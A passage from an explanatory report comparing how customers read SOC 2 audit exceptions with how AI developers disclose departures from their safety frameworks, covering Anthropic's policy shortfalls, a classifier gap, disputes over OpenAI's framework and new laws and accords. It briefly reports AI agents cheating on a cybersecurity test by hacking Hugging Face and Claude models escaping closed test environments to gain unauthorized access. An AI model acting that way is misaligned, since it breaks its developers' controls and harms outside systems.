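|---|---|---|
| No evidence, or too little, of a review of the SOC 1 report | 37 | 8 |
| Inappropriate reliance on the SOC 1 report for benefit payments | 10 | 1 |
| Inappropriate reliance on it for contributions | 1 | 1 |
| Inappropriate reliance on it for investments | 4 | Not listed |
| No review of the outside company's controls | 22 | Not listed |
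| No bridge letter for months that the report did not cover | 4 | Not listed |

The first row is worded slightly differently in the studies. The 2020 version also counts auditors who did not show they had considered the controls the plan itself was supposed to operate.

Neither study's list of internal-control failings includes reading the SOC 1 report but overlooking an exception, and an auditor who did this could leave a file that looked complete. The studies therefore measure a more basic failure, in which the file contains little or no sign that the auditor reviewed the report. Some of those auditors may have read it without documenting it.

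The drop from 37 audits in 400 to 8 in 307 may overstate the improvement because the samples were very different. Accounting firms that audited fewer than 25 plans a year supplied 71% of the earlier sample and 31% of the later one, and such firms have much higher failure rates. In the 2020 sample, they accounted for seven of the eight audits without adequate evidence of a review. Four of those seven came from the 20 audits by firms that audited one or two plans. Firms with 25 or more plans had one such case in 211 audits. Adjusted for the number of plans that each size of firm audits, the national rate in 2020 would be a little under 2%.

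Few of the worst cases were about SOC 1 reports in particular. Of the four from the smallest firms, three involved major failings in at least six areas of the audit, and the SOC 1 report was one of the things those auditors neglected.

Evidence from audits of public companies is harder to use. PCAOB inspectors send audit firms comment forms describing possible deficiencies. In *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), PCAOB staff discuss forms about auditors who did too little to test the data they used. According to Atwood's *PCAOB staff offers observations, recommendations for auditors’ evaluation of audit evidence* (2024), these made up 17% of the forms in both the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles.

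That 17% is a share of comment forms, so it does not measure how many audits had the problem. It also combines data from outside companies with reports that the audited company produced itself. RSM lists "using information produced by a service organization" as only one of several common problem areas in the PCAOB's document. An auditor could have this problem without missing any exception in a SOC report.

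### What carries over to SOC 2

The two kinds of report have a similar layout, so a reader can skip the exceptions in the same way.

The readers differ more. A plan auditor is a trained accountant who works under professional standards and knows that the Labor Department might ask for the file. Most people who receive a SOC 2 report have no such training and no inspector who might check their work, so the share of SOC 2 customers with no record of a review is probably well above 2%. But an auditor reads on behalf of a client, while a company like Ashby has more to lose from a careless reading because it is protecting its own payroll. Banks and other regulated customers also have duties to oversee vendors.

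The difference between large and small firms seems the most useful result for SOC 2. Someone who audits one plan may see one SOC 1 report a year, while a firm that audits 100 plans can train people to read them. If the same is true of customers, skimming would be most common at small companies that review a few vendors a year, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### What practitioners say

CertPro gives no survey or count to support its claim that most customers have never read a report. The claim also helps sell the guide, which promises to explain what readers have been missing.

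Centraleyes, which sells risk and compliance software, describes a different reader in *What Does a SOC 2 Report Look Like?* It claims that most people who request a report look only for the parts that answer their questions, including the scope, the opinion, the customer's own responsibilities and the exceptions. This is close to what the published guides recommend. Like CertPro, Centraleyes gives no figures, and the two accounts cannot both describe most customers.

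The auditors interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy said that many vendors seek a SOC 2 report because a contract with a business partner requires one. If the contract requires only that the vendor supply a report, the vendor complies by sending it, whether or not the customer reads it or the report contains exceptions. This could explain why reports go unread, but the auditors did not estimate how often that happens.

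Expert advice may contribute to customers not reading the exceptions. The SANS Institute advises readers to start with the system description, and a reader who stops there will miss every exception.

### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former client of Delve, accused the startup of helping to produce fake reports. Delve automates the collection of evidence for SOC 2 examinations. Its clients are mostly vendors in the sense used here, because they need reports to show to their own customers.

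According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), the central claim was that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports followed nearly identical templates and differed only in the client's name, logo and signature. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) adds that the shared text included the same grammatical errors. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve had given clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and had written the auditors' conclusions before any independent review.

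Delve denied this. It said its platform gathers information for independent, licensed auditors, who issue the reports and whom clients are free to choose. It admitted giving clients templates for documenting their processes, but not ready-made evidence. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the accusations fabricated and AI-generated, according to Blasting News' *Delve nella bufera* (2026). DeepDelver replied that Delve had not answered several charges, including one about public "trust pages" that listed controls the clients had never put in place.

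These are secondhand accounts of an anonymous post and the company's response. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary based on an article in Inc. magazine, describes the dispute as still unfolding. None of the four accounts reports a finding by a court or regulator. They mention that Delve turned off demo bookings and removed customer testimonials from its website, and that its investor Insight Partners deleted an article praising the company. A company and its investor might do these things in a public relations crisis whether or not the allegations were true.

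If the allegations are true, hundreds of vendors may have given worthless reports to customers who accepted them. That would be evidence that customers read the reports carelessly, but its strength depends on which parts of the reports were identical.

Any two SOC 2 reports should share some text, because the criteria come from the AICPA and auditors use standard wording for their opinions, but the system descriptions should differ because the vendors sell different products. If only the name, logo and signature changed, a payroll company and a photo-storage company would have had the same description. A customer that knew what it was buying could have noticed this after a few pages, so widespread acceptance would mean that few customers had read even the part SANS recommends. If the descriptions were tailored and the controls and tests were copied, a customer with one report might have seen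 nothing odd.

An absence of exceptions would not have alerted that customer either. DeepDelver alleged that the results were always positive, but CBIZ found no exceptions in about 45% of the reports it reviewed. Someone with several reports from the same source would have had a better chance of noticing a problem, because at CBIZ's rate, five reports chosen at random would all be free of exceptions only about 2% of the time. That percentage would be higher for Delve's clients if they were mostly young companies with few controls, since an auditor would have fewer chances to find a failure.

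It is also unclear how many customers accepted these reports. The leaked spreadsheet contained drafts, according to Blasting News, and some drafts may never have reached a customer. There is no count of the customers who asked questions or rejected a report in private. The public alarm came from a former client with leaked documents rather than from a customer who had read a report closely, which slightly supports the claim that customers skim reports.

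The case is better evidence of whether customers read the reports at all than of whether they read the exceptions, since the reports may not have contained any.

### What the AICPA told peer reviewers

Concern about copied reports is older than the Delve story. In a Journal of Accountancy article dated February 1, 2026, O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from some high-volume firms would be "exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". He did not name the firms, and Schellman competes with them.

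In May, the AICPA issued an alert to its peer reviewers. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that one SOC 2 file often doesn't reveal problems, so reviewers should find out how the firm uses outside compliance software, whether it finishes examinations implausibly fast, and whether it adapts them to each client.

If the risk seems high, the reviewer may select several SOC 2 examinations, often about five, from different partners at the firm. The reviewer then checks whether the reports have the same risk assessments, controls, sample sizes or tests as one another or as the previous year's reports. Examinations with such identical content do not meet professional standards. A firm found to have them is more likely to get a deficiency in its peer review report, and may have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review its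 completed work. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews on June 1.

This lets peer reviewers compare a firm's reports with one another, which a customer with one report cannot do. If nearly all of the reports were copies, reviewers could detect it by comparing almost any two. Partial copying is harder to detect: if 30% of the reports came from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two of them slightly less than half the time.

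Another limitation is that accounting firms undergo peer review every three years, so a firm that finished its review early in 2026 might not face the new comparison until 2029.

The U.S. Department of Labor has long doubted that clients can learn much from peer review results. Of the 307 plan audits in its 2023 study, 295 came from firms whose latest peer review result was "Pass". The department found major deficiencies in 96 of those 295, or about a third. It also found them in seven of the ten audits from firms with "Pass with Deficiencies". A poor result is therefore a useful warning, though bad work on a particular audit is still possible at a firm with a "Pass".

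The AICPA replies that peer review assesses a firm's whole practice, and that one weak engagement may not justify a lower result. That describes the program fairly, but it is little help to a customer who wants to know whether one SOC 2 report is sound. The figures concern benefit plans, and SOC 2 work could be better or worse. Customers should still treat the "Pass" that Mannepalli looks for as a minimum.

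### Customers who do object

Some customers do read reports. Mannepalli must have read the exceptions to spot one vendor's recurring access problems, and the Auth0 customer who asked about the bridge letter had at least noticed who signed the report.

Auditors also told the Journal of Accountancy that experienced business partners recognize a copied report and may reject it. Cook, of the IT audit firm Fortreum, called a rejected report worthless. Krull, of Baker Tilly, complained that a single bad report soon ends up on LinkedIn. Both men work for firms that charge more for thorough examinations, so they benefit if vendors fear rejection. They were also discussing objections to sloppy reports, not to exceptions in competent ones.

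Vendors' behavior is better evidence on exceptions, because it takes effort. They dispute findings, write replies, and seldom publish a report with a qualified opinion. They would have little reason to do this if no customer read the results. But they might do the same if only a few large customers read them, so their behavior does not help much in estimating the share of customers who do.

Nobody counts how often companies turn down vendors over exceptions. A company that does so has no reason to announce it, and the vendor has good reason not to. Customers that file reports without reading them go unnoticed too. The public record would therefore look much the same whether one customer in ten read the exceptions or six in ten.

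### Why skimming can make sense

For many customers, reading every exception would be a waste of time. Reading is worthwhile if the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost. Suppose a full review takes three hours, costs $300 in staff time, and changes the decision for one vendor in fifty. The review is then worthwhile if each changed decision saves more than $15,000 on average.

Ashby could easily pass that test because the bank details of 3,000 people are at stake. Dunmore could not, because it would accept Marlow's late removals whatever the details. Dunmore would do better to check that the report covers the right application and spend the rest of the time on a vendor that holds personal data.

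Reading time grows with the number of vendors. At three hours per report, a company with 200 vendors would need 600 hours a year, or 15 weeks of one person's work. A sensible manager would sort the vendors by the data they hold and closely read the reports of perhaps the top 20. The company would appear to skim the other 180 reports, even though its choice was reasonable.

An exception is also weak evidence by itself, since most reports that contain one still have clean opinions. The auditor has already weighed the exceptions to reach that opinion, and customers indirectly pay for that judgment. A customer who reads no further than a clean opinion is trusting an expert on a subject the customer may not understand. But the auditor asks whether the criteria were met for customers in general, and does not know that Ashby stores bank account numbers in the application.

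A small company that depends on a large vendor and has no realistic alternative will have to accept the risk that an exception reveals. Reading the exception still has some value, because the company could add a control of its own, as Ashby did.

Two other reasons for not reading the exceptions are rational for the individual but bad for customers as a whole. A procurement employee whose manager checks only that the report is on file gets no credit for finding an exception, and may get blamed for delaying the purchase. Customers can also rely on each other to read the report. If a bank reads it and makes Marlow adopt single sign-on, Dunmore benefits without having read it. But if every customer assumes another is reading, Marlow can leave accounts open for years without a complaint.

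### Making reports easier to use

The peer review changes should make reports more trustworthy, but they don't help a customer who reads no further than the opinion. Two other AICPA projects might help such customers. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's SOC 2 working group is writing educational material for report users and assessing whether the report meets their needs.

Training would help most with readers who open the report and misunderstand it, for example by taking a qualified opinion as proof that the vendor is unsafe. It is unlikely to help an employee who only has to file the document. Changing the format could help more people. If auditors had to put a one-page list of exceptions directly after the opinion, with the sample size and affected criterion for each, a customer could check it in a few minutes. In the earlier calculation, that would cut the cost of reading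 from $300 to perhaps $10, making it worthwhile to check far more vendors. Vendors would probably resist the change, because the list would also make exceptions more obvious to buyers who reject any vendor that has one.

The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, whose membership would serve as a badge for audit firms. It already runs a similar center for firms that audit benefit plans, and the U.S. Department of Labor found major deficiencies in 83 of the 276 audits by that center's members (30%), compared with 22 of 31 by other firms (71%). Much of the gap comes from size, since every sampled firm with 100 or more plans was a member, and large firms do better anyway. Among firms with 6 to 24 plans, members still did better on the simpler audits, with deficiencies in 15 of 34, compared with 8 of 10 for other firms. Careful firms may also be more likely to join, so membership itself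 might not have improved their work. Even then, customers could learn something useful about an auditor from the badge without reading the report.

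## How AI developers disclose departures from their safety frameworks

An AI developer's safety framework resembles the list of controls in a vendor's Type II report, and each developer chose its own promises, as Marlow did. The framework is a published policy in which the developer states how it will test its models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

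Marlow's auditor checked 25 leavers against the access logs and had to report the two failures. A safety framework does not come with a table of test results, so readers usually learn of a departure because the developer admits it or an outsider notices it.

### Departures, changes and incidents

Developers' disclosures often mix departures, changes and incidents. In a departure, the developer does not do what its framework said it would, as when Marlow's IT team took 11 days to close an account that it had promised to close within 24 hours. In a change, the developer rewrites the promise, as Marlow would if it extended the deadline to 72 hours. An incident is an event that causes or threatens harm, and it can happen without a broken promise. For example, an intruder could steal a Marlow employee's password and read personnel records even if every control worked as described.

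A developer may rewrite a rule because it has broken that rule, and an incident may reveal a departure from the framework that nobody had noticed.

### Anthropic's shortfalls in 2024

On October 15, 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported that it had not fully followed the old one. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls on its policy page.

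| What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update | Clarified the policy |
| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Began tracking such gaps |
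| Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin mentioned in the policy | Noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict such margins confidently |

Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. It used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, and it later extended the interval between evaluations so that teams would not rush. That is a fair defense of a short delay. The missing testing techniques matter more, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic said its results were still far enough from the danger thresholds.

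Readers had to take that on trust, as they do with a management response in a SOC 2 report. They also could not tell how common the problem was, because Anthropic wrote that "some" evaluations lacked the techniques, and it did not name the domain that lacked the buffer.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the shortfalls more gently than the policy page did. It said the company might have obtained "slightly better model performance" with standard techniques, and it did not mention the buffer. Readers had to follow a link to find the fourth shortfall.

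Three of the four remedies changed the policy's text, so the same conduct would probably not be a departure under the new version. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies as well as better tracking of compliance. California regulators had no reason to respond, since the state's law requiring developers to follow their frameworks was still more than a year away.

### Eleven months without filters

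Since February 2026, Anthropic has assessed the dangers of its models in Risk Reports, published every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires it either to keep its safeguards as the latest Risk Report describes them or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. A deviation therefore complies with this rule if Anthropic reports it.

The report of August 14, 2026, disclosed a serious departure. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched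 off blocking and logging, so nobody could find dangerous requests later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its safety framework to maintain protections that include classifiers. The gap opened under an earlier version, and it is debatable whether that version covered contractors' platforms. But the gap was at least a departure from what a reader would have assumed.

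To look for misuse, Anthropic had one of its models search every message that people sent through the platforms during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which Anthropic's own teams had produced. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

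This is a better response than most vendors give to an exception, because the search covered all the traffic rather than a sample. Its weak point is the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors, and that person's requests would have looked much like everyone else's. Subtraction gives 378 such transcripts. If the 30 came from those, finding nothing in them is compatible with up to about 34 of the 378 being bad, at the 95% level used earlier for Marlow.

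Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. Its February report had not considered the contractors' platforms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed only that report's section on automated research and development (METR, 2026), so the error was outside the review's scope.

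The public learned of the classifier gap about four months after it closed. The Next Web reported that Axios and most other outlets focused instead on a higher rating for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) put an unreleased model in its headline. A blog post the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted the gap and called the corrected rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

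The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the disclosures as moderately good news. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he writes that he had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them. He says this view depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst mistakes. Anthropic had a Claude model review a draft, and the review included an objection that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. Anthropic published the objection but kept the redaction, so readers cannot tell whether that incident involved a departure.

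### A disputed reading of OpenAI's framework

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the framework required special safeguards against such models acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

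OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy in this model. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents.

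OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its interpretation before the accusation, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that accompanied the model. It also deserves credit for applying the High rating as a precaution, since the card explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A developer that waited for proof would have avoided the dispute, so critics who punish the cautious choice may discourage it.

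But OpenAI published this interpretation alongside the model it exempted. If Marlow had announced on the day of the test that its 24-hour rule applied only to managers, the auditor would still have reported two late removals. OpenAI could have clarified the framework before the release, as the Midas Project argued. Readers could then have judged the new wording without a particular model in mind.

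The case had possible legal consequences because California's law on safety frameworks had taken effect in January. The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Without an auditor's findings, readers had only an accusation, a denial and a text that the two sides interpreted differently.

### Late and missing reports

A reader can easily check whether a developer published a report on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. In a draft framework in February 2025, xAI promised to publish a revised version within three months. It missed the May deadline, as the Midas Project pointed out, and published the framework in August. Outsiders had less information for judging the models during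 these delays, though the delays don't show that the models were unsafe.

Anthropic has faced a similar complaint about Mythos, a model it first shared with only some outside organizations. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic owed the public a discussion of how the model affected its earlier risk analysis. Anthropic's policy required this discussion whenever it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. The writer calls the matter mostly nitpicking, except that it may show Anthropic can't follow its own checklist.

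In the comments on *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, readers disagreed about whether sharing a model with selected organizations counts as "publicly" deploying it. One argued that a developer should not make ambiguous commitments if it objects to being held to them. Anthropic revised its rules on such discussions in version 3.3 of its safety framework, in May 2026. An auditor could not have settled the question by testing more items, because readers disagreed about what the commitment meant. In SOC 2 audits, vendors and auditors reduce this problem by agreeing on the wording of a control before testing it.

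### Dropping the pause pledge

The most important change to a framework so far is Anthropic's version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024 it repeated that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this unconditional promise with plans for Anthropic and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

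Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also says it remains free to pause at other times.

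Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a public standard. He says this did not require ironclad commitments. But a company faces less embarrassment if it can replace the standard before it falls short.

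Anthropic made this change openly, publishing the new text and its reasons. But if it now continues development in circumstances where the old policy required a pause, it will have no departure to report. A reader who counted departures from year to year would see an improvement, just as a customer would if Marlow gave itself five days to close accounts.

Smaller changes can have the same effect. The threshold in Anthropic's policy used to be AI that could "significantly help" certain groups develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Under version 3.3, it is AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report concluded that Anthropic's models may give relevant groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They may therefore have met the old one. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is worried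 about, which could be true, but readers would need both versions to see how much the conclusion depends on the wording.

Anthropic's policy page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has no such link for version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

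Both companies disclosed incidents, but an account of an incident does not establish whether the developer departed from its framework. In Fortune (2026), Calvin questioned whether OpenAI had done so. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards before development of a model with "Critical" cyber ability can continue. Calvin thought the internal model appeared to have met the criteria for "Critical", and the Midas Project's founder agreed. If they were right, OpenAI should already have had those safeguards. To answer them, OpenAI would have had to publish its rating of the model at the time and the evidence behind it.

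Readers reacted much more strongly to the incidents than to any of the departures. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR also began to examine Anthropic's cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of the company's agents and asks every organization that tests its models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices. Anthropic had already raised its rating for misaligned models in the August Risk Report, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

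Part of the difference is that a break-in has a victim who can demand answers, while the classifier gap had no known victim. But the gap left 50,000 people able to use models without the weapons filters for eleven months, and it could have mattered more if one of them had known about it.

### What the law asks

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the most detailed of the new laws on safety frameworks. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework. Their reporting duties depend on what has happened.

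| Event | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the framework | Nobody, unless another row applies | None |
| Material change to the framework | The public, with a justification | 30 days |
| Critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
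| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

A departure is thus illegal but usually not reportable, because most departures fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. The classifier gap would not have qualified, because it caused no known harm.

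For each new frontier model, developers must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the other steps they took to fulfill the framework. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Lawmakers amended the bill to reduce the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception, according to the legislature's analysis.

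These rules give a developer little reason to voluntarily disclose a departure from its framework. Disclosure gives the attorney general evidence of a violation and doesn't reduce the penalty, and a developer that says nothing breaks no duty to report as long as it makes no misleading claim. The main check is employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report a violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. The amendments removed contractors from this protection.

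The law may also not cover a departure from a company's best-known policy. Anthropic explains in a footnote to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses legal requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents. The attorney general would have to compare the classifier gap with Anthropic's framework under SB 53, which may not be that policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. Like California's law, it focuses on incidents rather than departures from safety frameworks.

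The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to covering departures. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own frameworks, including any failures and the reasons for them. They must also send each framework update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, which is faster than California's 30 days, but the update goes to a regulator rather than to the public.

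Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which could find departures that a developer has missed. Anthropic, for example, could not have reported its classifier gap while it was unaware of it.

### The pledges of September 2026

After the July incidents, AI companies made two voluntary promises that would bring in outsiders sooner than Illinois will. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on September 12 to do the same.

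On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single-page voluntary agreement. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

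Anthropic gave evaluators the most access. Its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the companies they assess. The same concern applies to an accounting firm that depends on its vendor clients.

Anthropic later gave six METR researchers access close to that of employees. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. METR could therefore report a departure from the safety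 framework even if Anthropic preferred not to disclose it. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, who do narrower reviews, still need its permission to publish.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. One of the two also said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, evaluators who depend on interviews would learn less from staff.

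On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get access to some internal resources, depending on the assessment, rather than the access an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge.

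Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and the terms of its work show how much an evaluator may be able to tell readers. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

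These projects mostly examine whether models are safe rather than whether the developer kept its promises. Anthropic also commits to an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, but does not promise in its policy to publish the result. If Anthropic confirms a breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk, it must tell its board and "may" tell the public.

The accord has moved more slowly. On December 3, 2026, the signatories met government officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance with the accord by the same date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a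 month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will presumably use.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not specify a testing method or appoint a common auditor. The auditors will report to each company's board committee. Marlow's auditor also works for the company it examines, but Marlow's customers receive the report. The accord's published outline does not give an AI developer's customers the right to receive the auditor's report.

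## Writing a period report on an AI safety framework

The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, but nobody has settled what those auditors should tell the public. A SOC 2 report is a useful model because it links each finding to a written promise, a test and the company's reply. Some of its conventions would work badly for AI developers, because a developer releases only a few models a year and its worst failures may be impossible to undo.

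*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer is following its own framework, which it calls a compliance review. An adequacy review assesses whether following the framework would keep the risk low enough. SOC 2 auditors do some of both, since they give an opinion on the design of controls as well as their operation. A developer that commissioned only a compliance review could get a clean result even if the commitments in its framework were weak.

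### Turning promises into tests

The easiest method is to grade each commitment as the developer wrote it, which lets readers match each grade to the text. But many commitments are too vague to grade. Homewood and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would meet that commitment whether or not it sought such input.

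The alternative closest to SOC 2 is to break each commitment into controls. In the paper's sample rubric, the objective is to keep the safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The developer has five controls for this, including naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control as implemented or not.

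The rubric would be more useful if the reviewer counted each control's failures and tested every control, as SOC 2 auditors do. Without a count, a "No" beside the quarterly threat review could mean that staff missed one review or all four. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer test a random set of controls for each objective, whereas a SOC 2 auditor tests every control and samples only the occasions on which it operated. If one of the rubric's five controls had failed, a reviewer who picked three at random would miss it 40% of the time.

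The paper also describes grading a process on a five-level scale. For a promise to forecast dangerous capabilities, the scale runs from little or no forecasting to forecasts as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. The scale would give more information than a yes or no, but the developer would have to define every level, and according to the paper, it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

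Either way, the developer or a firm it hires writes the controls, and the developer will be tempted to choose ones it already performs. The reviewer can limit this by publishing a list of the commitments with the controls for each, so that readers would notice a commitment that had none. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers name the commitments that are too vague to test, which would put some pressure on the developer to rewrite them.

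### One late test in six releases

Larkfield is an invented AI developer. Its safety framework says, "Before we release a model, we will finish all four dangerous-capability tests." The tests cover biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act without human control. In the year to December 31, Larkfield made six releases, of which two were new models and four were updates to existing ones. It released one of the new models, Model 5, before finishing the biological weapons test. It finished the other 23 tests on time.

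Larkfield could report this as "1 of 6 releases", in the style of Marlow's "2 of 25 leavers". It could also report "1 of 24 tests", or 4%, while a critic could report "1 of 2 new models", or 50%, and all of these would be accurate. Leavers are similar enough for a simple count to be informative, but a new model can carry far more risk than an update, and a developer could lower its fraction just by releasing more small updates.

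Marlow's auditor used a sample to learn about 600 leavers, whereas Larkfield's reviewer looked at all six releases and so did not need to estimate that year's failure rate. Six releases are very few for predicting future years, however. By the method used for Marlow, one failure in six is compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 58%.

Readers most need to know how dangerous the model could have been, how long people used it untested, and what the test eventually found. The fraction also leaves out all of this. Such events are rare enough that the reviewer can write a short account of each one instead.

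| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
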